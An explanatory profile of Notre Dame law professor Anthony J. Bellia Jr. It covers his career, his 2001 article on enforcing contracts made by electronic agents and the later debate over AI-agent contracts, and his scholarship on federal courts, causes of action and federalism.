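# Anthony J. Bellia Jr.: the career and scholarship of a Notre Dame law professor

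## Education, clerkships and posts at Notre Dame

Anthony J. Bellia Jr. is an American legal scholar and the O'Toole Professor of Constitutional Law at Notre Dame Law School in Indiana, where he has taught since 2000. He writes mostly about the powers of federal and state courts and the place of international law under the US Constitution. People who work on artificial intelligence tend to come across his name in citations to "Contracting with Electronic Agents," his 2001 article in the *Emory Law Journal*. An electronic agent is a computer program that carries out transactions for its user without a person reviewing each step, and Bellia asked whether the law should enforce deals that such programs make with one another. AI agents have revived the question. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) analyzes these systems using the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, and includes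 Bellia's article in a footnote listing influential writings, several of them about whether an AI agent can enter into a binding contract.

Notre Dame has two law professors named Bellia. Patricia L. Bellia also joined the faculty in 2000, and she is the one who specializes in technology. Her faculty page, Notre Dame Law School's *Patricia L. Bellia*, lists her subjects as constitutional and administrative law, cyberlaw, electronic surveillance and copyright. According to the school's alumni magazine, *Notre Dame Lawyer* (2001), in the spring of 2001 she was teaching a course on cyberspace and the law and had a forthcoming article about police searches of computers in other countries. Anthony's article on contracts and electronic agents dates from the same year, so a footnote from those years that cites only "Bellia" in a paper on law and computers could refer to either of them.

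### Training and practice

Bellia earned his BA in 1991 from Canisius College in Buffalo, New York, where he was a Truman Scholar. The Truman Scholarship is a federal award that helps pay for graduate study for students who plan to work in government or the nonprofit sector (Truman Foundation, *2025 Truman Scholars*, 2025). He received his law degree (JD) from Notre Dame in 1994.

Bellia was editor-in-chief of the *Notre Dame Law Review* as a law student. The post matters more than a student editorship in most disciplines because students run most American law reviews, choosing which professors' articles to print as well as checking the footnotes. Four of Bellia's full articles later appeared in the journal.

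After graduation he clerked for three federal judges, one at each level of the federal court system. A law clerk is a lawyer, usually a recent graduate, who helps a single judge with research and drafting, typically for a year or two, with duties that vary by court.

Judge William M. Skretny sat on the US District Court for the Western District of New York, a federal trial court. In district courts, one judge manages each case from the first filings onward, rules on motions and presides over any trial. A clerk reads the filings, researches the disputed points of law and drafts orders, often while the parties still disagree about the facts.

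Judge Diarmuid F. O'Scannlain sat on the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which reviews the decisions of federal trial courts in the western states. Appeals judges, normally three to a case, hear no witnesses. They use the trial record and the lawyers' written briefs to decide whether the lower court made a legal error. Before the judges hear the lawyers, a clerk typically writes a bench memorandum that sets out the facts, the arguments and the relevant law. The clerk may also help draft the opinion after the hearing.

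Bellia then clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia at the Supreme Court in the 1997–98 term, as one of four clerks in Scalia's chambers. The Court chooses nearly all of its cases, so its clerks help the justices decide which appeals to hear, a task that clerks on lower courts do not have. They also draft opinions and prepare memoranda and questions for oral argument.

After Scalia died in February 2016, a student group invited Bellia to lecture on the justice's legacy. The Observer's *Notre Dame law professor reflects on legacy of Justice Scalia* (2016) reported his view that only Ronald Reagan had been a more influential conservative in the twentieth century. A year later, Bellia published an article on Scalia's approach to implied rights of action, which are rights to sue that judges infer from a statute whose text does not grant them. Bradford R. Clark, the co-author of most of Bellia's later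 work, also clerked for Scalia, in the 1989–90 term, but the two clerkships were eight years apart and the men's first joint article dates from 2009.

Before he became a professor, Bellia also practiced law in Washington, D.C., as an associate at Miller, Cassidy, Larroca & Lewin. He litigated constitutional, criminal and commercial cases in state and federal courts. He spent at most a few years in practice, but the work gave him experience in both court systems before he began to write about how they relate.

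### The Notre Dame years

Bellia joined the Notre Dame faculty in 2000 and has stayed there. In 2007 he was a visiting professor at the University of Virginia School of Law. American law schools often use such visits to evaluate someone they may want to hire. Leiter Reports' *Major Retention Coup for Notre Dame* (2008), a March post on a philosophy blog that also follows the hiring of law professors, reported that both Bellias had turned down tenured offers from Virginia. The blog gave Patricia's fields as constitutional law and cyberlaw. It gave Anthony's as federal courts and did not mention technology, though his electronic-agents article had appeared seven years earlier.

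In the fall of 2014, Notre Dame made Bellia the first holder of the O'Toole chair, which he still holds. Thomas W. O'Toole, a former judge of the Maricopa County Superior Court in Arizona, and Elaine S. O'Toole endowed the chair. They gave the money to support the study and teaching of constitutional law, according to the school's announcement, *A.J. Bellia Named First O'Toole Professor of Constitutional Law*. Bellia is also a concurrent professor in the political science department.

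He was also the founding director of the law school's Program on Constitutional Structure. Constitutional structure is the way a constitution divides power among institutions, such as Congress and the courts or the nation and the states, as distinct from individual rights like free speech. The program supports courses and research and holds lectures and conferences, some of them at Notre Dame's London campus. Notre Dame Law School's news archive for October 2014 announced one for the following February on the common law in an age of regulation. Randy Kozel now directs the program, according to its home page, *Welcome to the Program on Constitutional Structure*. Bellia is also a principal investigator in the policy and practice lab on constitutional law and the rule of law at Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute.

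Bellia is an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. According to *ALI Elects 62 New Members*, the institute tries to clarify American law by publishing Restatements, Principles and Model Codes. A Restatement sets out in numbered rules what courts have decided in a field such as contracts, where much of the law comes from judges' decisions rather than statutes. These texts bind courts only if a court or legislature adopts them, but judges often cite the Restatements. The institute's profile, *Anthony J. Bellia Jr*, lists his areas of expertise as contracts, civil procedure and federal courts.

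Contracts is on his teaching list too. Notre Dame Law School's faculty page for Bellia names eight courses:

- Contracts
- Constitutional Law
- Civil Procedure
- Federal Courts
- Legislation and Regulation
- Federalism
- a seminar on federalism
- History of the Common Law

Each graduating class at the school chooses one teacher for an award. In spring 2015, Notre Dame Law School (2015) announced that Bellia had won it for the third time and would give that year's commencement address.

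### What he has published

In October 2026 the faculty page listed 26 full articles, three of them forthcoming. Bellia was the sole author of the nine articles from 2001 to 2007. The other 17 date from 2009 onward, and he wrote all of them with Clark except the 2017 article on Scalia.

| Period | Full articles | By Bellia alone | With Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2007 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2009 onward, with forthcoming work | 17 | 1 | 16 |
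| Total | 26 | 10 | 16 |

Bellia has also published two books. *Federalism*, a casebook (a textbook built around edited court decisions), came out in 2011, with a second edition in 2017. He and Clark published *The Law of Nations and the United States Constitution* with Oxford University Press in 2017. The page also lists seven shorter pieces, three of them in Italian, and a brief to the Supreme Court in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, a case about the Alien Tort Statute. That 1789 statute lets federal courts hear suits by foreigners for torts (civil wrongs such as assault) that violate the law of nations or a US treaty.

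Only two of his 26 articles are about contract law, and both are early. "Contracting with Electronic Agents" was followed in 2002 by "Promises, Trust, and Contract Law," which is not about computers. Counting titles is a crude measure and probably understates his interest in the subject, since he lists Contracts among his courses and the American Law Institute lists it first among his fields.

### The legal ideas behind the work

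"Federal courts," a term in those titles, is the name of a legal field. Every American state has its own courts, which can hear most kinds of dispute, and the national government runs a separate set. Open Casebook's *Preliminaries 2*, a free online textbook, explains that federal courts have only the jurisdiction (the authority to hear a case) that the Constitution and Congress give them. Scholars of federal courts study the limits of that authority, what law judges should apply within it, and how the state and federal systems interact.

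A case from 1824 shows why the boundary between federal and state jurisdiction is hard to draw. Article III of the Constitution extends federal judicial power to cases "arising under" federal law. Congress had chartered a national bank and allowed it to sue and be sued in federal court, but many of its lawsuits would be about matters governed by state law, such as unpaid debts. The Supreme Court held that these suits could still arise under federal law. The bank owed its existence to a federal charter, so the charter was a potential "ingredient" of any case involving the bank, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. That reasoning meant many ordinary disputes could go to federal judges. In *The Origins of Article III "Arising Under" Jurisdiction*, Bellia (2007) examined the early practice and argued that rules borrowed from English law had let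 federal courts enforce federal law while limiting their intrusion on state courts.

Federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, is the wider subject. It overlaps heavily with the study of federal courts because so many disputes about that division are over who decides a lawsuit. One question is whether Congress can tell state judges what procedures to follow when they hear claims under federal statutes.

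A court with jurisdiction may still have to dismiss a case if the plaintiff lacks a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring a particular claim and obtain a remedy. Suppose a statute forbids a factory to dump waste in a river and leaves enforcement to a government agency. If the factory breaks the law and injures a farmer downstream, the farmer may still lose at the outset if neither that statute nor any other law gives private people a right to sue. Much of the argument in this area is about whether only the legislature can create such rights or judges can too.

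General law was unwritten law that many jurisdictions shared and that courts applied without treating it as the law of any one state. American courts have largely stopped using it. Commercial custom is the standard example. Around 1800, a merchant in Philadelphia might hold a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money that passed from hand to hand much as a check can. If the payer refused, judges in Pennsylvania and New York would both look to the customs of merchants for the rule, although neither state's legislature had enacted it. Federal judges did the same until 1938, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that they must apply state law where no federal law governs a case.

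The law of nations was closely related to this general law. In the eighteenth century, the term meant the body of custom that governed relations among states, merchants and seafarers. It covered the immunity of ambassadors, the capture of ships in wartime and bills of exchange, among other things. Its modern successor is customary international law, which arises from the practice of states rather than from treaties. The two are not identical, and much of Bellia and Clark's work is about how American judges should treat the older category today.

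The contracts articles are closer to philosophy. A theory of contractual obligation explains why the law should hold people to their agreements. One theory is based on consent, meaning that the parties chose to take on the duty. Another is based on reliance, meaning that one side acted on the other's promise and would suffer a loss if the promise failed. For most bargains it makes no difference which theory is right, since the buyer both agreed and relied. But if a seller promises to deliver goods and backs out an hour later, before the buyer has done anything, the seller is bound under the consent theory and not under the reliance theory. A different difficulty arises when two computer programs settle a price while their owners are asleep, because no person agreed to that particular deal.

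## The 2001 article on contracts made by computer programs

"Contracting with Electronic Agents" appeared in the *Emory Law Journal* a year after Bellia joined the Notre Dame faculty. It is about whether courts should enforce sales that computer programs make without human review. For example, a manufacturer might run a program that tracks its stock and buys parts when they run low, and a supplier might run another that quotes prices and takes orders. The two programs could agree on a quantity and a price overnight, before anyone at either company sees the deal, and the manufacturer could then refuse to pay.

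Simple versions of such programs existed at the time. *Contracts and Electronic Agents* (Kis, 2004) describes Kasbah, an online marketplace where users had programs negotiate for them. A seller gave the program a target price, a lowest acceptable price and a tactic for lowering the price from the first to the second, and buyers' programs sent bids until one succeeded.

Deals like these fit badly with the rule that a contract needs the assent of both sides. Courts judge assent by outward words and conduct, so secret reservations do not count. Scholz (2017) points out in *Algorithmic Contracts* that a general intention to make a deal is not enough either. A party has to show that it accepts particular terms, and nobody had seen the terms in the overnight sale. The meaning of assent is unsettled even in contracts between people. Radin (2000) noted in *Humans, Computers, and Binding Commitment*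 that lawyers variously describe the minimum as a meeting of minds, voluntariness or consent, and called all of these terms fuzzy and contested. Bellia started from the premise that established doctrine gave no clear answer.

Lawyers could treat the program as a tool like a fax machine, so that whatever it sends counts as its owner's message, but unlike a fax machine, the program picks the price. They could also borrow from agency law, under which a purchasing manager can commit an employer to a contract. But a legal agent must agree to work under the principal's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to this.

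A more radical idea was to make the program a legal person, like a corporation. Kis cites Bellia's article on the difficulties. A program has no money to pay a judgment. Its owner could insure it, but then the owner would pay the premiums and the insurer would pay the claims, so the program's separate legal status would achieve nothing. It is also hard to say what the "person" would be if the software and hardware are in different places.

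### Why enforce the deal at all?

Since the rules did not settle the matter, Bellia turned to the reasons for having them. He considered how well each of the main theories of contractual obligation supports enforcing deals between electronic agents. He concluded that the strongest support comes from theories that base contractual obligation on protecting people's ability to pursue their reasonable objectives through reliable arrangements. Other theories may also support enforcement, but less firmly.

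An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of theory, though neither the example nor the reasoning comes from Bellia's article. Suppose the manufacturer has set its program to reorder whenever stock falls below 200 parts and to pay no more than $12 each. Overnight, the program orders 500 parts at $11 each, for a total of $5,500. The purchasing manager usually pays $8 each, or $4,000 for the same quantity, and cancels the order at eight the next morning.

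On a consent theory, a contract is much like a promise, a comparison that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* makes. If consent requires the manufacturer to have chosen the actual price, there is no contract, because nobody there chose $11. That version is awkward because it would also let the supplier back out of a sale at $8 that the manager was happy with. On a looser version, the manufacturer consented to the $11 price by choosing to run a program that could buy at any price up to $12. But if the limit had been $10 and a bug had made the program ignore it, the manufacturer would not have consented to the order, even though the supplier had no way of knowing.

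Defenders of the looser version can point to standard-form contracts, which people routinely sign without reading. The legal theorist Randy Barnett argues that signers consent to be bound by the form, except for terms beyond the bounds of reason. Scholz doubts that the comparison applies to programs whose workings nobody can follow, because the customer could have read the form, while neither side can know in advance what terms such a program will produce.

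Reliance theories avoid the problem of who agreed to what. Barnett (1996) explains in *The Death of Reliance* that they treat contractual duties as imposed by law, much like the duty not to injure other people. At eight in the morning the supplier has not yet relied on the order, so the manager can cancel without owing anything. If the supplier had already spent $600 on packing and freight, it would have a claim, but naturally for the $600 it lost, not the $5,500 price. Reliance theories therefore offer little help to a supplier that wants to plan next week's production around last night's orders.

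The theories Bellia favored do better here. Both companies have a reasonable objective in using programs, which is to trade at night without staff. Neither could count on the arrangement if the other were free to drop any order it disliked in the morning. So the manufacturer owes $5,500, even though nobody there saw the price and the supplier has not yet spent anything. The theory is also limited to reasonable objectives. If a misplaced decimal point had produced a price of $1,100 a part, or $550,000 for the order, the supplier could hardly say that collecting it was a reasonable objective. Cases in between are harder, such as the one in which the program ignored the $10 limit. Reliability favors the supplier there, but the general principle does not settle how much of the risk of faulty software a buyer should bear.

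### Promises between people

Bellia returned to the justification of contract the following year in "Promises, Trust, and Contract Law," published in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*. He treated people's need to trust each other's promises as central to justifying a law that enforces some of them. He also responded to the worry that legal enforcement damages the personal trust it is supposed to protect.

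The worry is easiest to see if keeping a promise shows character. *Promises and Trust* (Friedrich and Southwood 2011) cites the philosopher Dori Kimel for the idea that people can repair a reputation for trustworthiness by keeping their promises. If a builder finishes a job on time only because the customer could sue, the customer learns little about the builder's character. Bellia replied that enforcement need not weaken such relationships and can help people build them, because making and keeping enforceable promises helps people pursue many goods. Suppose a small bakery would never risk a large first order with an unknown mill unless it could sue if the flour did not arrive. After ten good deliveries the two owners trust each other, but they might never have started doing business without legal enforcement.

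Both articles justify enforcement by what it enables people to do, and both treat being able to count on other people as the main benefit. Neither depends on a meeting of the minds. Scholz describes a group of theories that seem close to this position, in which obligation grows out of trust between individuals and an act of will is relevant but not decisive. Personal trust is a poor fit for the overnight order, though, because the two owners may never have heard of each other. The 2001 argument requires only that each company can depend on the arrangement.

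### What the statute settled

By 2001, states were already adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that covers contracts made by computer programs. A national body of state law commissioners drafted it in 1999, and 49 states have now enacted it. Its definition of an electronic agent covers any automated means that someone uses to act or respond "without review or action by an individual," from a simple stock-ordering script to a system built on a language model.

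Section 14 directly covers the overnight sale. Two electronic agents can form a contract by interacting, "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person, as a shopping website does. According to the drafters' official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

In a passage that Scholz quotes, Bellia wrote that the new legislation had "not resolved the difficult enforceability questions," and that where its conditions were not met, it gave no clearer answer than the common law. The wording of section 14 largely supports him. It says that a contract *may* arise without human review, which removes one objection to enforcement but does not make every exchange between programs a contract. According to Kis, UETA leaves whether a contract exists to the rest of contract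 law, and a party can still argue that it never assented. Ohio's enacted version, which appears in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, also leaves the terms of the deal to the law that otherwise governs it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar gap. Under that act, the use of an electronic agent is no reason to deny a contract legal effect, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." But the two companies would be arguing about whether the order for 500 parts is attributable to the manufacturer when the program ignored its price limit. A judge deciding that case, or a legislature thinking about changing the rule, needs some view of what contract law is for.

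In 2026, US lawyers apply the same statutes to purchases by AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that an agent can probably bind its user to a purchase the user never reviewed. But it describes a large exception under UETA, which lets individuals cancel a transaction if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. Companies cannot remove this right through their terms of service. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also describes the error rule as a way for users to reverse some agents' purchases. Providers therefore have a reason to add confirmation prompts and spending limits, and many shopping agents are still not fully autonomous. Consumer protection and antitrust law also apply, for instance if a provider steers users toward its own goods. Courts have usually adapted contract law to new technology one case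 at a time, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) calls it an open question whether that will be enough for AI agents.

### How later scholars used the article

Scholz, writing sixteen years after Bellia, thought courts and legislatures were no closer to a workable approach. Her examples came from high-speed trading, where algorithms choose prices within milliseconds and their owners cannot predict the trades. She argued that contracts made by such opaque algorithms are probably unenforceable under existing law, because the company using the algorithm intended only to trade and never accepted the particular terms.

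Scholz proposed treating such algorithms as "constructive agents." They would not be legal persons, but courts would treat the companies using them as principals under agency law. A company could authorize the algorithm in advance or ratify its contracts afterward by knowingly accepting their benefits. She suggested that a company could show the necessary intent by running a second program that reports on the first in real time, by insuring against surprises, or by having a person approve each transaction. Human approval is the simplest option, but it loses most of the benefit of automation. A program whose every deal is reviewed by a person would also not be an electronic agent under UETA's definition.

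In 2016 a hacker exploited flaws in the code of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software without managers, and took about $50 million in cryptocurrency. Under Scholz's approach, the fund's code could bind its investors as an agent binds a principal, so they should not be able to recover the money from the hacker. She accepted this harsh result, arguing that it would encourage people to write and fund such code carefully, but allowed that other policy reasons might limit what code can commit people to. Bellia's theory seems to point the other way, because it is hard to see draining a fund through a bug as a reasonable objective that contract law should protect.

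Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* cites Bellia's article in two footnotes, one listing influential writings and the other listing earlier legal work on artificial agents. Neither discusses his argument. Kolt calls a 1992 paper by Lawrence Solum on legal personhood for AI the seminal article. Kolt's subject is broader than contract formation. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, and he asks what the agent may do along the way, when it must report back and who pays if it causes harm. Kolt's article has since appeared in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, Bellia's old journal.

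Scholz and Kolt both rely on agency law, but Mik (2026) warns against applying its principles to AI indiscriminately. Mik draws this warning from an article by Deborah DeMott, the reporter for the current Restatement of agency law, which Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. For example, the law often treats a principal as knowing what the agent knows, and Mik notes that it is unclear whether the user of an AI agent should count as knowing every piece of information in the underlying model. Bellia's 2001 conclusion does not depend on the analogy to agency, since it rests on the interests of the people using the programs.

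### Do the reasons for enforcement need minds?

James Toomey, who teaches contracts at the University of Iowa, makes the most direct challenge to enforcing such deals. In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) argues that the law has no reason to enforce language model output that is entirely disconnected from what any person intends. David Hoffman, a contracts scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, set out the argument and replied to it in May 2026.

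Hoffman explains in *Agentic...Zombies?* that Toomey imagines one language model offering 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepting. An onlooker would see a deal. If contracts depend only on outward signs, this is a contract and the state should enforce it, which Toomey considers absurd. He concludes that outward signs matter only as evidence of what people actually agreed to. The usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for personal autonomy or protection of those who relied on a promise, all refer to somebody's mental states, and the models have none.

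Bellia's theory largely withstands this objection. Its "reasonable objectives" are the objectives of people, so it gives no reason to enforce an exchange between two models that nobody is using to trade. It does give a reason to enforce the sale of the 500 parts, because a manufacturer wanted parts and a supplier wanted to sell them. Toomey's view also allows enforcement in some of these cases, since two people can agree beforehand to accept whatever a program decides, and a court can then enforce their agreement. The two views differ on companies that have made no such agreement and whose first contact is through their programs.

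Hoffman thinks most disputes will be of this kind. One of his examples is a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions in a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause making its owner cover certain losses of the suppliers. On Monday the staff take delivery and pay the invoices as usual, and the company keeps the goods, though nobody there agreed to the clause in any ordinary sense. Hoffman argues that the suppliers' reliance and the cost of litigating what each owner wanted are reasons to enforce such deals. He also worries that if "my agent did it, not me" became a good defense, companies would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim the results.

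These reasons still refer to people's minds, because the suppliers relied and the owners might behave strategically. They therefore do not refute Toomey's claim that every justification for contract is ultimately about people. But they weaken the idea that those people must have known the terms, and Hoffman and Bellia hold similar views on that point. Hoffman also objects that Toomey makes too little use of section 14, which Hoffman reads as simply attributing an agent's acts to whoever deployed it. He treats E-SIGN as equivalent, but that reading is probably too strong for the federal act, which makes attribution a condition and does not supply it.

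Even if both companies are bound, they may disagree about what the contract requires. Hoffman's later post, *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, considers a deal with ambiguous wording. Dan Gervais and John Nay had argued that contract law never considered what anyone was actually thinking, so an AI agent's lack of a mind makes no difference. Hoffman thinks this is only partly right, because courts faced with ambiguous words sometimes ask what the parties understood, and may question the person who drafted them. Questioning an AI agent is much less useful. It composes a new explanation each time, and even the reasoning it recorded when it made the deal may not reflect what produced its decision.

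The rest of the contract may be a better guide. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked readers to predict them. Language models that saw only the remaining text chose correctly 88% of the time, against 59% for experienced lawyers and about half for lay people. But people had negotiated those contracts, and about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models got only about 60% of unusual terms right. Two programs trading for the first time might produce terms that follow no settled pattern, and a court would then have less basis for filling a gap.

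## State courts, federal power and the Constitution

In *Federal Regulation of State Court Procedures* (2001), published in the *Yale Law Journal*, Bellia asked whether Congress may tell state courts how to handle lawsuits that arise under state law. Congress had just done this in the Y2K Act of 1999. Many computers could not process dates after December 31, 1999. Congress feared a wave of weak lawsuits over the problem, so it set rules for those suits in both state and federal courts.

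Bellia gives the example of a physician whose new billing software cannot handle the year 2000, and who sues the developer in state court for breach of contract and fraud. State law might let the physician sue at once with a short complaint. Under the act, the physician must first notify the developer, which gets 30 days to respond and 60 to fix the problem. If the fix fails, the physician must file the complaint with a statement of the damages and the facts behind them.

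The Supreme Court had recently limited federal control over the other branches of state government. In 1992 it struck down a law that made states provide for the disposal of radioactive waste, and in 1997 it struck down one that made local sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers. Courts are a harder case because Article VI of the Constitution expressly binds state judges to federal law. State courts generally have to hear federal claims and must follow any federal procedure that is part of the claim, but the physician's claim comes from state law.

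Bellia found his answer in conflict of laws, the rules for deciding which jurisdiction's law governs a case with ties to more than one. Alexander Hamilton had used this idea in *The Federalist* to explain that state courts could hear federal claims just as a New York court could hear a dispute under the laws of Japan. By long tradition, a court that applied foreign law to the parties' rights kept its own procedure, a rule Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1806. Bellia concluded that each state controls the procedure in its own courts. In his view, the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the national government, therefore bars Congress from dictating that procedure in state-law cases.

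Some early federal statutes appear to contradict Bellia's position, but he replied that the procedures in them each served a right that Congress itself had created. A 1790 act, for example, required courts to appoint three people skilled in maritime affairs when a crew claimed that its ship was unseaworthy.

He also considered the objection that if Congress could turn Y2K claims into federal claims, it must be able to take the smaller step of regulating state court procedure. He doubted that Congress could convert all of the claims. He also denied that regulating procedure was a smaller step, because federal courts could hear federal claims at federal expense, while regulating procedure alone leaves the states to handle the cases.

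On practical grounds, he argued that rules of procedure depend on one another. New York forbade plaintiffs in medical malpractice cases to state the sum they wanted, because inflated figures had damaged doctors' reputations. The Y2K Act, which was supposed to protect defendants, would require the figure if the malpractice involved a date failure. Louisiana let plaintiffs win punitive damages by showing that their case was more likely true than not, while the act required clear and convincing evidence. A state may set a low burden of proof because it is strict about what the plaintiff has to prove. If Congress changes only the burden, the result is a right to damages that neither government designed.

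The practical argument is stronger than the historical one. Hamilton was explaining which courts could hear federal claims. Conflict-of-laws rules developed between equal sovereigns, whereas federal law is supreme over state law. Bellia acknowledged that the Supreme Court had never expressly held that states have exclusive control of their procedure.

### A test at the Supreme Court

Two years later a county made the same argument to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jinks v. Richland County* (2003). Carl Jinks had died in a South Carolina detention center in 1994, and his widow sued the county in federal court under federal and state law. The judge rejected the federal claim and dismissed the state ones, so she filed those again in state court, where a jury awarded her $80,000. The state's supreme court reversed because the deadline for suing had passed. A federal statute pauses the deadline while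 such claims are in federal court, but the state court held that Congress could not apply that rule to suits against a county.

Richland County argued that Congress may not prescribe procedure for state-law claims, and the Supreme Court's opinion cites Bellia's article as a statement of that view. The Court unanimously ruled against the county in an opinion by Justice Scalia, for whom Bellia had clerked five years earlier. Scalia assumed for the sake of argument that Congress might have less power over procedure than over substance, but he treated filing deadlines as substantive. In 1871 the Court had upheld a law that paused such deadlines during the Civil War. Scalia added that the Court was not giving Congress unlimited power over practice in state courts.

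The ruling only partly undercut Bellia's thesis. In a footnote, Bellia had said he did not question Congress's power to pause state deadlines while a federal court decides whether to hear related state claims, since such a rule helps the federal courts do their work. Scalia upheld the statute on much the same ground. However, Bellia had also relied on old cases that classed deadlines as procedure. Scalia answered that the meaning of "procedure" depends on why a court is distinguishing it from substance. If so, a definition from conflict of laws cannot by itself show what Congress may do. The decision left open whether Congress can impose rules like the physician's notice period.

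Bellia later examined the related question of Congress's power over which cases state courts may hear. Bellia (2006) covered both federal criminal prosecutions and claims under state law.

### What counts as a cause of action

Judges and scholars use the idea of a cause of action to argue about what cases Congress may send to federal court, who may bring them and when a court may grant a private remedy. Many of them appeal to history. In "Article III and the Cause of Action" (*Iowa Law Review*, 2004), Bellia objected that the concept has changed, so an argument that reads the modern meaning into an eighteenth-century case can go wrong.

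In the eighteenth century, a plaintiff in a common-law court had to fit the facts into one of several forms of action, each with its own requirements. A passerby hit by a thrown log sued in trespass, while one who later tripped over the log in the road sued in trespass on the case. If the facts fit a form, the plaintiff could sue, and nobody had to ask whether a legislature had created a private right to sue. The first Congress told federal courts to follow the forms of writs used in the states where they sat.

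This history bears on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). Martha Sandoval sued Alabama for giving its driver's license test only in English. Federal regulations barred state agencies that took federal money from using practices with discriminatory effects. Scalia wrote for a 5–4 majority that private people could not sue to enforce those regulations, because Congress had not given them that right. Earlier courts had granted remedies without looking for such a right. If they were using established forms that Congress had told them to use, they were not inventing rights to sue, and their practice may not count against Scalia's reasoning.

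In *Justice Scalia, Implied Rights of Action, and Historical Practice*, Bellia (2017) classified early causes of action as local rather than general law and examined how Congress had authorized federal courts to use state causes of action. Modern judges cannot apply this history directly because the forms of action no longer exist.

Preis's *How the Federal Cause of Action Relates to Rights, Remedies, and Jurisdiction* covers the same centuries but draws a more general conclusion. He finds that the federal cause of action is largely distinct from rights and closely tied to remedies, and that it is separate from jurisdiction unless Congress says otherwise or a government is immune from suit. Bellia was more concerned with how the meaning of "cause of action" had changed.

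### Federal law made by state judges

The third of these early articles is about unwritten federal law, and its background is *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins was walking beside railroad tracks in Pennsylvania at night when something projecting from a passing train hit him. The railroad argued that he was a trespasser under Pennsylvania court decisions and that it owed him very little care. Tompkins sued in federal court, where the judges applied general law, which required ordinary care, and a jury awarded him $30,000.

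The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that "there is no federal general common law." Federal judges must instead apply state law, including the decisions of state judges. But on the same day, Brandeis applied what he called federal common law to a dispute over the La Plata River, which Colorado and New Mexico share. The Court has since allowed unwritten federal law in a few other areas, such as admiralty and the rights and duties of the US government.

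Most scholars had asked when federal judges may make federal common law. In *State courts and the making of federal common law*, Bellia (2005) pointed out that state judges make it too, and asked what justifies their doing so. The river case, which came from the Colorado courts, is an example. A ditch company had sued after a state official cut off its water under an agreement with New Mexico. Colorado's judges had to decide whether the company's rights could override the agreement, although no federal statute settled the question.

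The usual theories of federal common law hold either that federal judges have an inherent power to make it or that Congress delegates that power to them. Bellia argued that neither theory explains why state courts can make it too. Article VI binds state judges to follow federal law but does not authorize them to make it. He argued instead that state courts make federal law out of necessity. A court with a duty to decide a federal claim has to decide it even where the law has a gap, so judges could not obey a command to hear federal claims without ever making new federal law.

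But Bellia thought necessity did not justify every rule a state judge might choose. He argued that state judges should try to work out what existing federal principles require and leave new policy to Congress. He found that state courts had historically described their decisions this way, and suggested that scholars reconsider whether federal judges have any more freedom.

Bellia noted that his account takes the judges at their word. This is an obvious weakness in the historical evidence, because a judge who is making policy has good reason to deny it. He also reported that state and federal courts had sometimes adopted conflicting rules, which suggests that existing principles do not always settle the matter.

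### Sovereign states at the founding

Bellia and Clark also studied why the states keep authority that the Constitution does not mention. Several of the states' protections, including the rule against commandeering state officials, do not appear in its text. In "The International Law Origins of American Federalism" (*Columbia Law Review*, 2020), they looked for the basis in the word "States." The colonies had declared themselves "free and independent states" in 1776, and under the law of nations a state was a sovereign that gave up its rights only in clear terms. Bellia and Clark argue that the states therefore kept whatever the Constitution did not clearly take away.

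There is evidence on the other side. The Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, left the states every power not "expressly" delegated to Congress. The Tenth Amendment omits that word, and Marshall relied on the omission when he upheld the national bank in 1819. Abraham Lincoln went further in 1861 and argued that the Union was older than the states. If he was right, the states never had full sovereignty to surrender. Bellia and Clark discussed the nature of the Union in a separate 2024 article.

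"The Federalism Canons as Ordinary Interpretation," published in the *Northwestern University Law Review* in 2026, applies Bellia and Clark's approach to statutes. Federalism canons are rules that courts use to avoid reading a federal statute as an intrusion on the states. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), for example, the Supreme Court declined to apply a federal age discrimination law to Missouri's requirement that its judges retire at 70, because Congress had not clearly included them. Critics see such canons as a way for judges to favor the states over what Congress wrote. As the title indicates, Bellia and Clark defend the canons as part of ordinary reading. Their defense is more convincing to readers who already accept that only clear language can displace state authority.

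Bellia also teaches from this material. His casebook, *Federalism*, was the first American one on the subject, according to Notre Dame Law School.

In nearly all of this work, Bellia takes a term that lawyers still use, such as "procedure," "cause of action" or "State," and asks what legal rules an informed reader in the founding era would have attached to it. This method is a useful check on modern assumptions, but it works less well where the founding generation disagreed. For instance, Hamilton thought state courts could hear all federal claims, while Justice Joseph Story thought they could hear only those they would have had power to hear without the Constitution.

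### The argument over *Erie*

The method has drawn Bellia and Clark into a dispute over whether *Erie* was right. *A General Defense of Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* quotes one critic, Suzanna Sherry, who calls the case "the worst decision of all time." According to the University of Chicago Law School, the constitutional scholar William Baude's research interests include the case's "dubious legacy." A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, sets out the case for general law. On that view, general law was never supreme over state law, but state and federal governments both used it when no other law controlled, and *Erie* wrongly suggested that all American law must be either state or federal.

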